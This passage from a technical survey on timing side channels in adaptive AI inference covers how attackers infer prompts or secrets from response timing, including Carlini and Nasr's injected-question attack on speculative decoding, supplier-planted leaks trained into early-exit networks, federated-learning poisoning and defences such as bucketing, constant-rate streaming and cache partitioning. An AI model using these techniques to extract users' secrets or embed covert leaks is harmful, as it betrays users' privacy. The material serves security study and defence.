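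Even when a server lets each token exit separately, the reply may not arrive any sooner. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) notes that tokens that exit early may have to wait while others in the batch go through the whole model. As with layer skipping, better serving software could remove this wait and restore the timing channel. In one version of DREX, Liu and colleagues' serving system, tokens that need the deeper layers wait for a joint pass every few steps, while requests whose tokens have exited continue. Pauses in a user's reply would then depend on that user's own text again. Liu and colleagues did not test for leaks, but their design makes a leak likely if the service streams its replies.

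Batching should do less to hide the timing signal from speculative decoding. Liu and colleagues report that one step of a 70-billion-parameter model took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests in the batch and 28.1 milliseconds with 47, so nearly tripling the batch added only 2.7 milliseconds. When the large model rejects a draft token, the user waits for another whole step, which takes about nine times as long as the delay added by the larger batch. An observer should therefore often still be able to detect the rejection, although long new prompts that join the batch can cause larger delays.

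### When noise protects and when it raises the price

On commercial services in 2026, a single measurement could reveal a large enough timing gap despite noise. Sun and Xiao sent requests to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini interfaces, each containing either a very long new prompt or a 64-token prompt, chosen at random. An observer could tell which kind of prompt a request contained from its time to first token about 99.9 per cent of the time on Anthropic, 90 per cent on OpenAI and 99.6 per cent on Gemini. The contrast was extreme, since many of the long prompts had at least 98,000 tokens. But some differences in real use are just as easy to detect, such as a long stored document or half a minute of hidden reasoning, and ordinary noise gives users almost no protection in those cases.

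In one part of the same experiment, either noise or the size of the services protected users well. Sun and Xiao also timed short requests sent just before and after the long or short prompt, and found that one customer's work did not visibly delay another's. For the requests sent just after, even the upper limits of their estimates correspond to guessing right about 52 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had observed such delays on laboratory servers, where a few requests share one queue. On these large services, at least for the models and routes they tested, an attacker apparently can't learn about a stranger's prompt by timing their own unrelated requests.

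Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether the attacker can repeat the measurement. An eavesdropper who sees only one reply can't reliably distinguish timings that differ by much less than the noise, such as those of neighbouring exits on a fast processor. Refining the timing profile doesn't remove this limit, because the eavesdropper still has only one reading of the victim's picture. If the victim keeps sending pictures of the same subject, each reply adds evidence, and noise only delays the inference.

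Noise mostly creates more work for attackers who send their own requests, and they can reduce that noise. *Hidden Web Caches Discovery* (2024) describes "timeless" timing attacks on web servers, which Van Goethem and colleagues introduced. The attacker puts two requests into a single packet and checks which reply the server finishes first. Because the requests cross the network together, network delays cancel out, leaving only the noise that arises after they reach the server. An eavesdropper can't use this method, because the victim decides what to send and when. A long, unreliable connection may therefore protect a user from an eavesdropper but do little against another customer of the same service who sends probes.

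## How the attacker's powers change the threat

An eavesdropper can time only the requests the victim sends. Other attackers can share the victim's hardware, choose what the model computes, or alter the model before anyone uses it. The table lists six positions an attacker may hold. Many attacks combine two of them, since even an eavesdropper usually needs an account with the same service to build a timing profile.

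| Position | What it adds | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| On the network path | Times and sizes of the victim's encrypted packets | Very: internet providers and Wi-Fi operators hold it already |
| Fellow customer | Practice on the same model, and probes of any cache shared with the victim | Very: it takes only an account, though separate caches leave little to probe |
| On the same machine | Precise timing of shared hardware, such as processor caches | Unlikely for outsiders if the servers run nothing but the model; automatic for whoever operates the machine |
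| Able to add text to the victim's prompt | Questions about a secret, asked as often as necessary | Possible for the maker of an app built on another firm's model |
| Able to influence training | A leak about a property the attacker chooses | Possible where several organisations train a model together |
| Supplier of the model | Full control over which inputs take which path | Every supplier has the power, but many have easier ways to spy |

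Carlini and Nasr describe three ways an attacker can get onto the network path: running the victim's internet service, breaking into a router, or placing a device on the same wireless network. From there, the attacker can try to infer the topic of a conversation, as McDonald and Bar Or did. An attacker who is only another customer of the same service mostly depends on a shared cache. Sun and Xiao found no sign that customers of large commercial services could detect another customer's long prompt from the delay it caused.

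Getting onto the machine that runs the model is harder. The attack in *GATEBLEED*, for example, needs a program on the same processor core as the model. Drean (2025), in *What About Side-Channels?*, argues that dedicated servers remove much of this risk. Drean co-founded Tinfoil, a company that runs models on hardware designed to hide prompts even from its own staff. Tinfoil's machines run only its own code, so an outsider would have to break in before timing anything on them. A cloud company that rents parts of one machine to different customers can't rely on this protection.

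### Making the victim repeat a secret

Carlini and Nasr's active attacker can add text to the victim's prompt and trigger repeated requests, but can observe only the timing, not the prompt or the reply. Their example is a company that offers a research tool built on another firm's language model. The user's question stays on the user's device, where the tool inserts it into a template that the company controls. The tool can send the same question many times with different added text while the company times the encrypted replies.

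The example is somewhat artificial because a company that writes the tool could usually make it send the company the question directly. It would need timing only if somebody inspected the tool or restricted where it could send data. An attacker might instead hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant reads alongside private information. This requires no control over the software, but the attacker gets only one request each time the assistant reads the text and still needs a way to time the replies.

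In the first experiment, the victim's prompt was one of 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. The attacker could add any of 100 pieces of text to it, such as a request to answer like a pirate. Carlini and Nasr ran all 100,000 combinations in advance, recorded the gaps between packets for the first 100 tokens of each reply, and trained a separate classifier for each addition. During the attack, the victim's unknown question was sent once with each addition, and the attacker combined the 100 classifiers' guesses. This identified the question every time for all five efficient inference methods tested. When Carlini and Nasr ignored network delay, 20 additions were enough.

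An attacker who can make the victim repeat a prompt can identify it even if the timing of each reply reveals very little. Picking one question out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and an eavesdropper who sees a single reply would have to get them all from its timing. With 20 replies to the same hidden question, each has to contribute only 0.5 bits of new information on average, and with 100 replies, 0.1 bits.

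The method works only if the attacker has a list of candidate prompts that includes the real one. It also becomes less practical as the list grows, because a million candidates would require 100 million practice queries.

### Questions that only the larger model answers correctly

Carlini and Nasr's second attack exploits speculative decoding to recover secrets that are not on a short list. The victim's prompt contained a number between 1 and 1,000 and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker can't read the reply, so tricking the model into repeating the number wouldn't help. Instead, they ask a yes-or-no question and infer the answer from the timing. For example, they might ask whether the number begins with 4, worded so that the small draft model always proposes "no".

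1. If the number does not begin with 4, the large target model agrees with "no". It accepts that token and perhaps several of the proposals after it, so the second token arrives right behind the first.
2. If the number does begin with 4, the target model answers "yes". It rejects the draft's "no" and everything after it, so the second token has to wait for another round of drafting and checking.

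The first token takes about the same time in both cases, but an attacker can tell them apart by the delay before the second token. That delay includes another pass of the large model, so ordinary network noise would rarely hide it.

The attack depends on the wording of the question. When Carlini and Nasr asked "Is the first digit in the number X?", where X is a digit, the timing revealed the answer only 56.2 per cent of the time. Both the small draft model and the large target model could answer such a simple question, so the target model usually accepted the draft model's proposal whatever the answer was. Carlini and Nasr then had GPT-4o rephrase the question in 20 ways, tested each version on 1,000 random numbers, and repeated the process with the ten best versions for ten rounds. The best question was "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?" With this wording,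 the draft model always answered no, the target model was right 97 per cent of the time, and the timing revealed the answer 97.2 per cent of the time.

The search cost 20 cents in calls to GPT-4o and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. With 1,000 test numbers, the standard error of the 97.2 per cent success rate is about half a percentage point, so luck in choosing among about 900 candidates can explain only a tiny part of the improvement. Success rose from 97.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter target model to 99.3 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter draft model.

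If yes and no are equally likely, a question that works 56.2 per cent of the time gives about 0.01 bits of information, and one that works 97.2 per cent of the time gives about 0.8 bits. Repeating the weaker question would not help much, because most of its failures occur when the two models agree, not because of random delay, and so would probably recur each time.

These experiments show why an attacker can learn much more by choosing queries than by only watching replies. The pace of an ordinary reply depends on its subject, style and predictability, and a single digit in the prompt barely affects it. A chosen question makes the delay depend almost entirely on that digit. The attacker can also test the question on their own account with known numbers, and can ask follow-up questions about the same secret.

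Carlini and Nasr present the attack as a way to steal phone and credit card numbers, but the secret they tested had at most four digits, and a longer number would be harder to recover. Finding one digit can take nine questions. If each answer is right 97.2 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all nine will be right 77 per cent of the time, and the attacker would get ten digits right only about 8 per cent of the time. Carlini and Nasr suggest using the answers to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand numbers, then finding the right one with their first attack. Asking about doubtful digits in several wordings should also help.

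They also tried to design the added text by calculation instead of trial and error. Someone who has both models' weights can compute how a small change to the text would alter each model's probabilities. Response time itself can't be used in such a calculation, so they replaced it with an approximation:

T(x) ≈ t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) · [P_target(y|x) − P_draft(y|x)]

Here t₁ and t₂ are the fast and slow response times, and P(y|x) is the probability that a model begins its reply to prompt x with the word y, such as "yes". The more the two models disagree about that word, the slower the reply should be. Carlini and Nasr used GCG, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens in the added text to increase a chosen quantity.

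GCG, which needs access to the model's weights, worked when the victim's prompt came from a small known set, taking fewer than 100 steps and less than half an hour. It failed when the attacker's text had to work for a large range of possible secrets. Carlini and Nasr found this surprising because their search by rephrasing, which does not need the weights, had already produced text that worked across such a range. The failure therefore reflects the optimisation methods of 2024 and does not show that the secrets are safe.

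### A model built to leak

Adding text lets an attacker exploit timing differences a model already has, but the model's supplier can create new ones. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian and colleagues consider a cloud company that provides an early-exit image classifier and the servers it runs on. An enclave, a contract or privacy law prevents the company from looking at customers' pictures or the classifier's answers, and the company can't change the software while it's running. But the company trained the model and can time every request.

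The company first picks a property, such as whether a face belongs to a white man, which can be unrelated to the classifier's task. It then trains the network so that pictures with this property leave at one chosen exit and other pictures leave at other exits. The customer gets correct answers at the expected speed, while the company learns from each response time whether the picture had the property.

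A picture leaves at an exit if the network's confidence there is at least 0.9, so the company has to control confidence without spoiling the answers. For the chosen exit, training minimises

L = L_smooth + λ · Cov(H(f(x)), z)

where f(x) is the exit's list of class probabilities for picture x, H is their entropy, z is 1 if the picture has the property and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

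The first term uses label smoothing. Training normally pushes a network to give the correct class a probability of 1. Tian and colleagues kept that target for pictures with the property but lowered it for all others. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.6, the lower target is 0.4 for the correct class and about 0.07 for each of the other nine. The correct class still has the highest probability, so the network can learn the right answer, but with too little confidence to exit early.

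The second term is the covariance between entropy and the property. It is negative when the model makes more confident (lower-entropy) predictions for pictures with the property than for the rest. Minimising it widens this gap in confidence.

At all earlier exits, the company reverses the roles of the groups, so that the network stays uncertain about pictures with the property and they continue to the chosen exit. It trains later exits normally. Tian and colleagues showed that both changes matter by removing them one at a time from a network that recognises 50 people. Without the change at the earlier exits, only 0.4 per cent of the pictures of white men reached the chosen exit and left there, compared with 79 per cent in the full attack. Without the change at the chosen exit, 90 per cent of the pictures of white men left there, but so did many others, and fewer than half of the pictures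 leaving there showed white men.

The company starts from a normally trained network and adds the manipulation in a second round of training. When the researchers used the manipulated objective from the start, the classifier's accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower.

### How well the planted leak works

Tian and colleagues tested ten properties in four collections of pictures. Each network had four to six exits, and the chosen exit was the second-to-last. The table shows six of these properties. Precision is again the share of flagged pictures that have the property, and here the flagged pictures are those that leave at the chosen exit. Recall is the share of pictures with the property that leave there, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column gives the best F1 score without manipulation, whether from random guessing or from one of two methods that used the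 exits of an unaltered network.

| Classifier's task | Property | Share of pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 50 people | White man | 14.5% | 96.4% | 79.5% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Classify race | Child | 16.4% | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Classify race | Older person | 19.3% | 89.4% | 50.2% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Recognise objects | Grey picture | 10.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
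| Detect breast cancer | Adenosis | 6.6% | 43.1% | 53.6% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Detect breast cancer | Fibroadenoma | 11.4% | 45.2% | 78.2% | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Across all ten properties, the average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. These figures assume that the company knows each picture's exit. If the company instead inferred the exit from the running time on a graphics processor, which it could do correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, no figure changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

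The attack was weakest on microscope pictures of breast tissue. The classifier separated benign from malignant tissue, while the company wanted to detect two benign conditions, adenosis and fibroadenoma. Distinguishing types of tissue is harder than the classifier's own task, so the extra training disturbed the network more. It reduced the early-exit speed-up from 3.17 to 2.62 times for adenosis and from 2.89 to 2.18 times for fibroadenoma. Even so, a picture that left at the chosen exit was more than six times as likely to show adenosis as a random picture.

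A customer would have trouble noticing the manipulation. With the main network design, accuracy never fell by as much as 1.3 percentage points, and in the face tests it mostly rose, for example from 91.8 to 93.9 per cent for the network that leaked which faces were white men's. The rise may have come from the second round of training, which the unaltered networks didn't get. The comparison could therefore hide some loss of accuracy caused by the manipulation, but a customer would not have an equally trained clean network to compare with. Speed may be a better clue. On one task, the speed of a smaller design called MobileNet fell from 2.79 to 2.04 times that of the full network, though a customer who never saw the clean version would have little reason to find 2.04 suspicious.

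Uneven exits would not prove tampering, because networks that nobody has tampered with also send some kinds of picture to early exits more often than others. Changing the exit threshold does not remove the leak. In the two tasks where the threshold was varied, precision stayed above 80 per cent at every setting from 0.5 to 0.99.

As with the mole pictures, precision depends on how common the property is. The figures for white men imply that about 0.5 per cent of other pictures also left at the chosen exit. If only one picture in 100 showed a white man, precision would fall from 96 to about 61 per cent. For a property found in one picture in 1,000, about six of every seven flagged pictures would be false alarms.

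One network can leak several properties. Tian and colleagues assigned white men, non-white men and non-white women each to a different exit and kept precision above 83 per cent for every group. They also tested an attack by a supplier who provides only the main network and leaves customers to add and train their own exits. This supplier can't know where the exits will be, so they trained the network to leak at any exit in the last 40 per cent of its layers. Precision was still above 64 per cent and recall above 54 per cent, averaged over random placements. The attack finds nothing if a customer puts no exit in those layers.

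The experiments ran fairly small convolutional networks on one picture at a time, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a server that processes large batches. The researchers also trained and tested each network on pictures from the same collection. A customer's photographs could differ more from the supplier's, which would probably weaken the link between the property and the exit.

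### One participant among several

The attacker doesn't have to supply the whole model. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Typically, each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them. Ten hospitals could build a mole classifier this way without sharing any photographs.

In *FedLeaks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) studied a participant who uses this process to create a timing channel. Their method produced strong timing channels compared with honest training on three datasets and three kinds of adaptive network. The existing defences they tested work against naturally occurring leaks but were inadequate against planted ones, and reduced accuracy or speed so much that the model became impractical without extensive retraining.

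A participant has much less control than a supplier. If a coordinator averages the changes from ten equal hospitals, each hospital contributes only a tenth of the result, and the honest participants keep training the network on its proper task. The method worked despite these limits. The danger is also harder to trace to anyone, because the organisation that eventually runs the model may be honest and unaware of the leak.

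However, the participant must still be able to time the victims' requests. A cloud company can do this on its own servers, but a hospital that helped train the model would need a second position, such as one on the network path. Its distance from the server would then matter again. In Tian and colleagues' enclave test, the fifth of six exits in one network took 16.2 milliseconds and the sixth took 18.4. With the 1.1 milliseconds of noise on the 700-mile internet connection described earlier, an eavesdropper could use one reply to tell these two exits apart about 84 per cent of the time. On a graphics processor, as shown earlier, one reply would reveal very little about which of two neighbouring exits was used.

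### Timing under private inference

Private inference is meant to protect prompts even from the company that runs the model. The model runs in an enclave, and the user's device encrypts each prompt so that only software inside the enclave can read it. Before sending anything, the device checks an attestation, a hardware-signed certificate that identifies the software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that smaller providers already sell such services and that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference.

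An enclave hides what it computes but not necessarily how long it takes. Someone outside the enclave still has to deliver the encrypted prompt, assign processor time and collect the encrypted reply, and can record when each happens. The service could hide the running time completely only by making easy requests take as long as hard ones, which would eliminate the faster replies that adaptive inference provides.

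Providers acknowledged this limit in 2026. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says that packet timing remains visible to the company and its infrastructure suppliers, and lists timing attacks among the threats the service does not protect against. Tinfoil pads streamed replies to hide the size of each piece of text, and gives each customer a separate cache. But it also counts the tokens in every reply for billing, so it knows the exact length of a language model's output without timing it. Cohere's *Security Model* for its encrypted service also names the timing and size of traffic as a remaining risk.

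The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute for Google and found a different timing problem. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that timing in the relay that hides users' internet addresses might reveal who sent a request under certain conditions, and rates the flaw hard to exploit. Google replied that requests from many users create enough noise to make it difficult to link a request to a person. This is a reasonable defence while the service is busy, but it gives less protection at quiet times or to someone whose requests an attacker can observe repeatedly.

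Hiding the sender can also limit the harm from other timing leaks. OpenPCC, a private-inference standard described on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, anonymises customers partly because request timing may reveal something about their data. An observer might then infer that somebody sent a picture of a malignant mole without learning whose it was. Anonymity helps less when the input identifies the person, as a photograph of a face does.

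An attacker who controls the machine can also observe much more than reply times. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest operator of a server with Intel's TDX, which runs whole virtual machines in an enclave. They attacked the step that divides a prompt into tokens. The software looks up each piece of text in a table, and it accesses different places in memory for different pieces. The operator can't read that memory, but can temporarily block parts of it to see which part the software accesses next, and can check which small blocks of data have recently entered the processor's cache. The table's layout is public, so the operator can work out the tokens from these memory accesses.

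Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed text from a single trace per prompt that was on average 91.5 per cent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Protecting the graphics processor would not help, because this step normally runs on the main processor. Intel excludes such attacks from the threats TDX is meant to stop. The researchers informed Intel and six companies that rely on this kind of technology, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

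Drean argues that Tinfoil can make these attacks very difficult by limiting the rate of requests, because an attacker needs thousands of samples to extract anything meaningful. That may be true of many attacks on hardware, but rate limits do nothing against Hornetz and colleagues' attack, which needed only one trace, or Tian and colleagues' supplier, who needs only one running time. Drean's other main safeguard, keeping strangers off the machine, does not stop an attacker who already operates it.

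### Why a supplier would bother with timing

A dishonest supplier that runs the model as an ordinary service can read every input, so it has no reason to train a special network and recover one property of the input from the response time.

Even private inference services have had weaknesses that were easier to exploit than timing. Miller describes three that came to light in November 2026. At the provider Phala, attackers breached a server that was running in a developer mode that bypassed its protection. At NEAR AI, an administrative function without a password let an attacker run malicious code. At Venice, the key used to encrypt replies travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the replies. Such weaknesses would expose whole conversations. Anderson and colleagues add that the hardware's designer could always build in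 a way to extract data, because practical AI inference has to process the data unencrypted.

Timing becomes useful as providers close these openings. Auditors can read the source code to look for instructions that copy a prompt, and attestation can show that the same code is running. Weights are much harder to inspect. *Model-as-a-Trojan (2026)* explains that scanners for downloaded models look for malicious code that runs when a model loads, not for behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Tinfoil's attestation covers the exact weights as well as the code, and anyone can compare a public model's fingerprint with the published version. This would expose a provider that secretly swapped the model, but the fingerprint would still match if the publisher had manipulated the weights before releasing them.

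Timing also leaves little evidence. A supplier would find it difficult to explain a program that sends photographs to an outside server if somebody found it, but a network that finishes early on some faces behaves much like a legitimate one. The supplier doesn't have to move any data out of the enclave, because the company running the servers has ordinary reasons to record response times.

A supplier of a language model might still prefer other methods. It could train the model to write slightly longer replies when a prompt has some property, then read the property from the token count on the bill, without using early exits. If the model can use tools, the supplier could do more by manipulating its weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes an agent that leaks data through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An image classifier in a well-audited enclave has no such tools, and its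 encrypted answer can have the same length for every picture, so response time may be the only signal left for a supplier who wants to spy on its users.

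## Which defences close which leaks, and at what cost

Timing reveals something about an input only if the input affects the execution path and the path affects the time an observer sees. In a shared cache, one user's request also has to affect how quickly another user gets a reply. A defence can remove any of these dependencies, but most reduce the speedup that adaptive inference is meant to provide.

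### Changing which inputs exit early

A provider can close the leak by switching off the early exits, so that every picture runs through every layer, but this also removes the speed-up. In Tian and colleagues' study, one unaltered network ran 2.16 times as fast with early exits as without them.

Kannan and colleagues traced the leak to using one exit threshold for every class, and proposed two compromises. The first, Per-Class Exiting, gives each predicted class its own threshold so that all classes exit early about equally often. If predictions of the spoken words "on" and "off" both exited early 48 per cent of the time, one exit decision would no longer help to tell them apart. But the policy can't guarantee equal rates, since they may differ again on a new user's data. The second compromise, Confidence-Guided Randomness, decides at random whether to exit, with probabilities that favour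 the choice the per-class thresholds would make. Some inputs then exit before the network is confident, which reduces accuracy, and others continue unnecessarily, which adds time.

Both remedies equalise exit rates between predicted classes, but neither specifically protects a property the network does not predict, such as a person's race when the network estimates age.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to develop efficient multi-exit networks that resist side-channel attacks (*Reinforcement learning-based efficient multi-exit neural networks against side-channel attacks*).

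Tian and colleagues tested a simpler kind of randomness against a leak they had planted themselves. When a picture passes the confidence threshold at an exit, it leaves with probability p and otherwise continues. As they lowered p from 1 to 0.1, the attack's F1 score and the network's speed-up both fell.

Randomised exits expose fewer users, but a fast reply still reveals as much about a user's picture as before. If only half of the confident mole pictures could leave at RANet's first exit, the fast cluster would shrink from 23.35 to about 11.7 per cent of the pictures. About 95 per cent of those would still be benign, because a picture still has to pass the threshold to leave there. An average score can hide this, since guessing from fast and slow replies would be right 60.5 per cent of the time on a balanced set, down from 71. A user who sends the same picture several times also gives it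 several chances to exit early.

Tian and colleagues suggest that a customer could weaken a planted leak by training the network further on trusted data, or detect it by inspecting the weights, but they tested neither idea.

### Releasing answers at fixed times

A server can also let pictures exit early but hold every answer until the slowest path would have finished. All replies then take equally long, so their timing reveals nothing about the path. Users lose the whole speed-up, but the provider still saves computation, since the processor can start on another picture while the finished answer waits.

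Allowing a few release times recovers some of the speed. If replies can leave at only k moments after a request arrives, an observer sees one of k possible delays, so the timing of one reply leaks at most log₂(k) bits, and the timing of n replies leaks at most n · log₂(k) bits.

One of Tian and colleagues' networks shows the trade-off. Its six exits took 2.27, 4.54, 6.79, 9.59, 16.15 and 18.37 milliseconds in an enclave. The table assumes that each exit handles a sixth of the pictures.

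| Release times (ms) | Average wait (ms) | Most that one reply can leak |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as ready | 9.6 | 2.58 bits |
| 4.54, 9.59, 18.37 | 10.8 | 1.58 bits |
| 9.59, 18.37 | 12.5 | 1 bit |
| 18.37 | 18.4 | 0 bits |

Using three release times adds only 1.2 milliseconds to the average wait. But a diagnosis of benign or malignant contains at most 1 bit, so even two release times could in principle reveal it completely.

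How much the release times reveal depends on where the provider puts them. RANet's three time clusters leaked about 0.22 bits about the diagnosis. If the server releases answers at two times, just after the first exit and just after the last, the leak is still 0.22 bits, because the revealing fast cluster remains separate. If it moves the earlier release to just after the second exit, the leak falls to about 0.08 bits. This assumes that most pictures in both slower clusters were malignant. A provider therefore needs to know which exits are revealing before choosing the times.

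Release times are also less precise in practice. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* found that a real system cannot draw sharp boundaries between release times. This made bucketing less effective, although it still reduced the leak significantly.

A fixed response time is harder to choose if the provider does not know the longest possible running time. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that delays a system's outputs so that their timing leaks only a bounded amount of information. The operator can set any bound, with some loss of performance. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the approach to servers with many clients, using a mitigator that predicts response times from past behaviour and enforces the predictions.

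Suppose the prediction starts at 5 milliseconds and doubles whenever an answer is late. An answer that takes 18 milliseconds misses the release times at 5 and 10 milliseconds, so the prediction rises to 20. Every later answer that is ready within 20 milliseconds leaves on schedule, and an observer learns nothing new from its timing. The leak therefore depends on the number of late answers rather than the number of queries, and answers soon stop being late. The drawback is that one slow input can delay the answers to everyone's later queries.

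The 2011 paper's main insight is that predictions can depend on any public information. An eavesdropper can already see roughly how large an uploaded picture is, so the server can allow more time for large pictures without revealing anything new.

All these schemes control when the reply leaves, so they do not stop the GATEBLEED attack, which detects whether the processor's matrix unit has been idle. To stop it, the server would have to keep the unit powered, reset it whenever the core switches to another program, or fill the time with real matrix multiplications.

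### Sending tokens at a constant rate

A language model streams many tokens, so a server has to hide the gaps between them as well as the initial delay. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one message per fixed interval. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and keeps the rest for later. Every message must look the same size to an outside observer.

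Shortening the fixed interval between messages reduces users' waiting time but uses more bandwidth. Carlini and Nasr calculated both effects from the delays in GPT-4o's replies in different languages. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased bandwidth by 50 to 300 per cent. Sending one every 80 milliseconds increased bandwidth by less than 10 per cent and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. These overheads are modest because the gaps between GPT-4o's tokens seldom became very long.

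A faster model would need a shorter interval. Sending one token every 80 milliseconds limits a user to 12.5 tokens per second, so a model that writes 100 tokens per second would seem eight times slower than it is.

Speculative decoding makes it harder to choose a sending rate, because predictable text can be ready about twice as fast as unpredictable text. The slower rate makes predictable text take about twice as long as necessary, while the faster rate leaves about half of the messages empty when the text is unpredictable.

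Constant-rate sending hides the pattern of fast and slow stretches, but the stream still stops when the reply ends. With an interval of 80 milliseconds, at least 90 per cent of the messages carried real tokens, so an eavesdropper could count them and estimate the reply's length quite closely. The eavesdropper would still have much of the information needed for the attacks that infer a translation's language or a classifier's label from reply length. To stop these attacks, the server would have to keep sending empty messages until the reply reached one of a few standard lengths.

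### What providers changed after Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or's attack used both packet sizes and packet times, but the best-documented fixes change only the sizes. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, OpenAI added a field of random text, varying in length, to each token in its streamed responses. Microsoft Azure copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, had already added a field with the same name and purpose in response to the earlier attack on token lengths.

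This padding leaves the bursts and pauses from speculative decoding visible. A Security Boulevard article on Whisper Leak also lists bundling tokens and controlling the output rate among the providers' responses. A controlled rate would hide some of the timing, but the article is weak evidence that any particular provider uses one.

iTnews reports that, according to Microsoft, the change in Azure weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. This seems reasonable for an eavesdropper who searches ordinary traffic for one rare topic, because most of the classifiers that used timing alone would produce far too many false alarms. It is less reassuring if the eavesdropper has only a few possibilities to distinguish, as in Pouryousef and colleagues' test with six kinds of task.

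McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: bundling several tokens into each packet, inserting extra packets and adding random padding. Each made the attack less accurate, but none eliminated it.

### Why random delay is weaker than a schedule

A provider might prefer to add a random delay to each reply, since this adds less delay than making everybody wait for the slowest path. Tian and colleagues simulated this by adding the absolute value of a normally distributed number to each running time, to represent dummy computation after an exit. As they increased the spread, both the attack's F1 score and the speed-up fell.

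The largest spread tested for the random delay was probably 1 millisecond. At that setting, the delay averages 0.8 milliseconds per reply and has a standard deviation of about 0.6 milliseconds. The networks themselves took between 1.96 and 4.40 milliseconds for a full run on a graphics processor. By the method used earlier for network noise, an attacker who can time the same input repeatedly would need about 58 measurements to distinguish two exits 0.26 milliseconds apart with a 5 per cent error rate.

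The attacker can do better by looking at the fastest reply, because this kind of random delay can be close to zero but never below it. The fastest of 20 replies typically contains only about 0.06 milliseconds of added delay. Repeated probes reveal the distribution of any random delay, and the attacker can then look for a shift in it. With a fixed release time, every probe shows the same value.

Random delay helps against an eavesdropper who sees only one reply. But if the connection added no noise, about one in five replies from the earlier of those two exits would still arrive before the later exit could have answered, and so would identify the exit with certainty.

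Addagada simulated random delay as a defence for shared caches, using normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The noise cut the success rate of an attack that compares timing patterns across many prompts from 100 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An attack that tests individual values still succeeded every time, but noise could not have affected that result because the simulation gave the attacker direct knowledge of whether an entry was in the cache. A hit took 5 milliseconds in the simulation and a miss took 50. An attacker who had to rely on those times would still judge one probe correctly about 87 per cent of the time, which is too often for the noise to count as protection.

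### Separating users who share a cache

A shared prefix cache needs different defences, because the attacker learns from the speed of their own requests. The simplest defence, full partitioning, gives each customer a separate cache. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, shares only text it classifies as harmless. Addagada's KVGov lets customers find only the cached text they created. Mirage leaves the cache shared and delays suspicious requests. The table compares their costs, along with the effect of matching text in larger units.

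| Defence | What remains exposed | Cost in speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full partitioning | Users of one customer's application, if they share its cache | Time to first token rises by 2.3 to 8.9% (13-billion-parameter model) or 8.3 to 38.9% (70 billion) | Measured by Chu and colleagues |
| SafeKV | Private text that the classifier marks as shareable | Up to 40.58% less overhead than full partitioning | Measured by Chu and colleagues |
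| KVGov, whole prompt | The same as full partitioning | 1.3 microseconds per key, plus the loss of sharing between customers | Key cost measured; protection simulated |
| KVGov, private part only | The shared opening | About 7% of the time that caching saves | Extrapolated by Addagada |
| 16-token units | Fields in known templates, and single guesses | Up to 15 tokens computed again per prompt | Follows from the matching rule |
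| Mirage | One guess per user at full speed, and a small timing difference | Under 1.5% for public text; about 270 milliseconds for a probed prompt | Measured in *Mirage* |

Full partitioning reduces performance most when different customers send the same text. Chu and colleagues examined one collection of prompts in which 63.1 per cent of the work could be reused from other users' requests and none from a user's own. Partitioning would remove all the benefit of caching there, but would matter much less for long private conversations. *Mirage* measured a larger performance loss than Chu and colleagues did. In its tests with 500 simulated users who sent public prompts, partitioning raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46 per cent on a 14-billion-parameter model.

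SafeKV treats each new piece of cached text as private until it has checked the text. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, a small language model looks for less obvious private information, and a larger model decides the uncertain cases. These checks run in the background, so users do not wait for them. If the pattern of reuse later looks like probing, SafeKV makes the text private again. In the best case, throughput was 2.66 times as high as with isolated caches.

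Protection then depends on whether the classifier recognises what is sensitive. *Mirage* reports a success rate of at most 2 per cent for its attacks on SafeKV, compared with 1 per cent or less under full partitioning. But those attacks looked for names and medical conditions, which a classifier can easily learn to recognise. It may miss a contract that contains no personal details but is confidential because the deal itself is secret.

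KVGov uses vLLM's option of mixing a secret value into the first block's hash. Addagada gives each customer a different secret, σ:

h₀ = H(σ, block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

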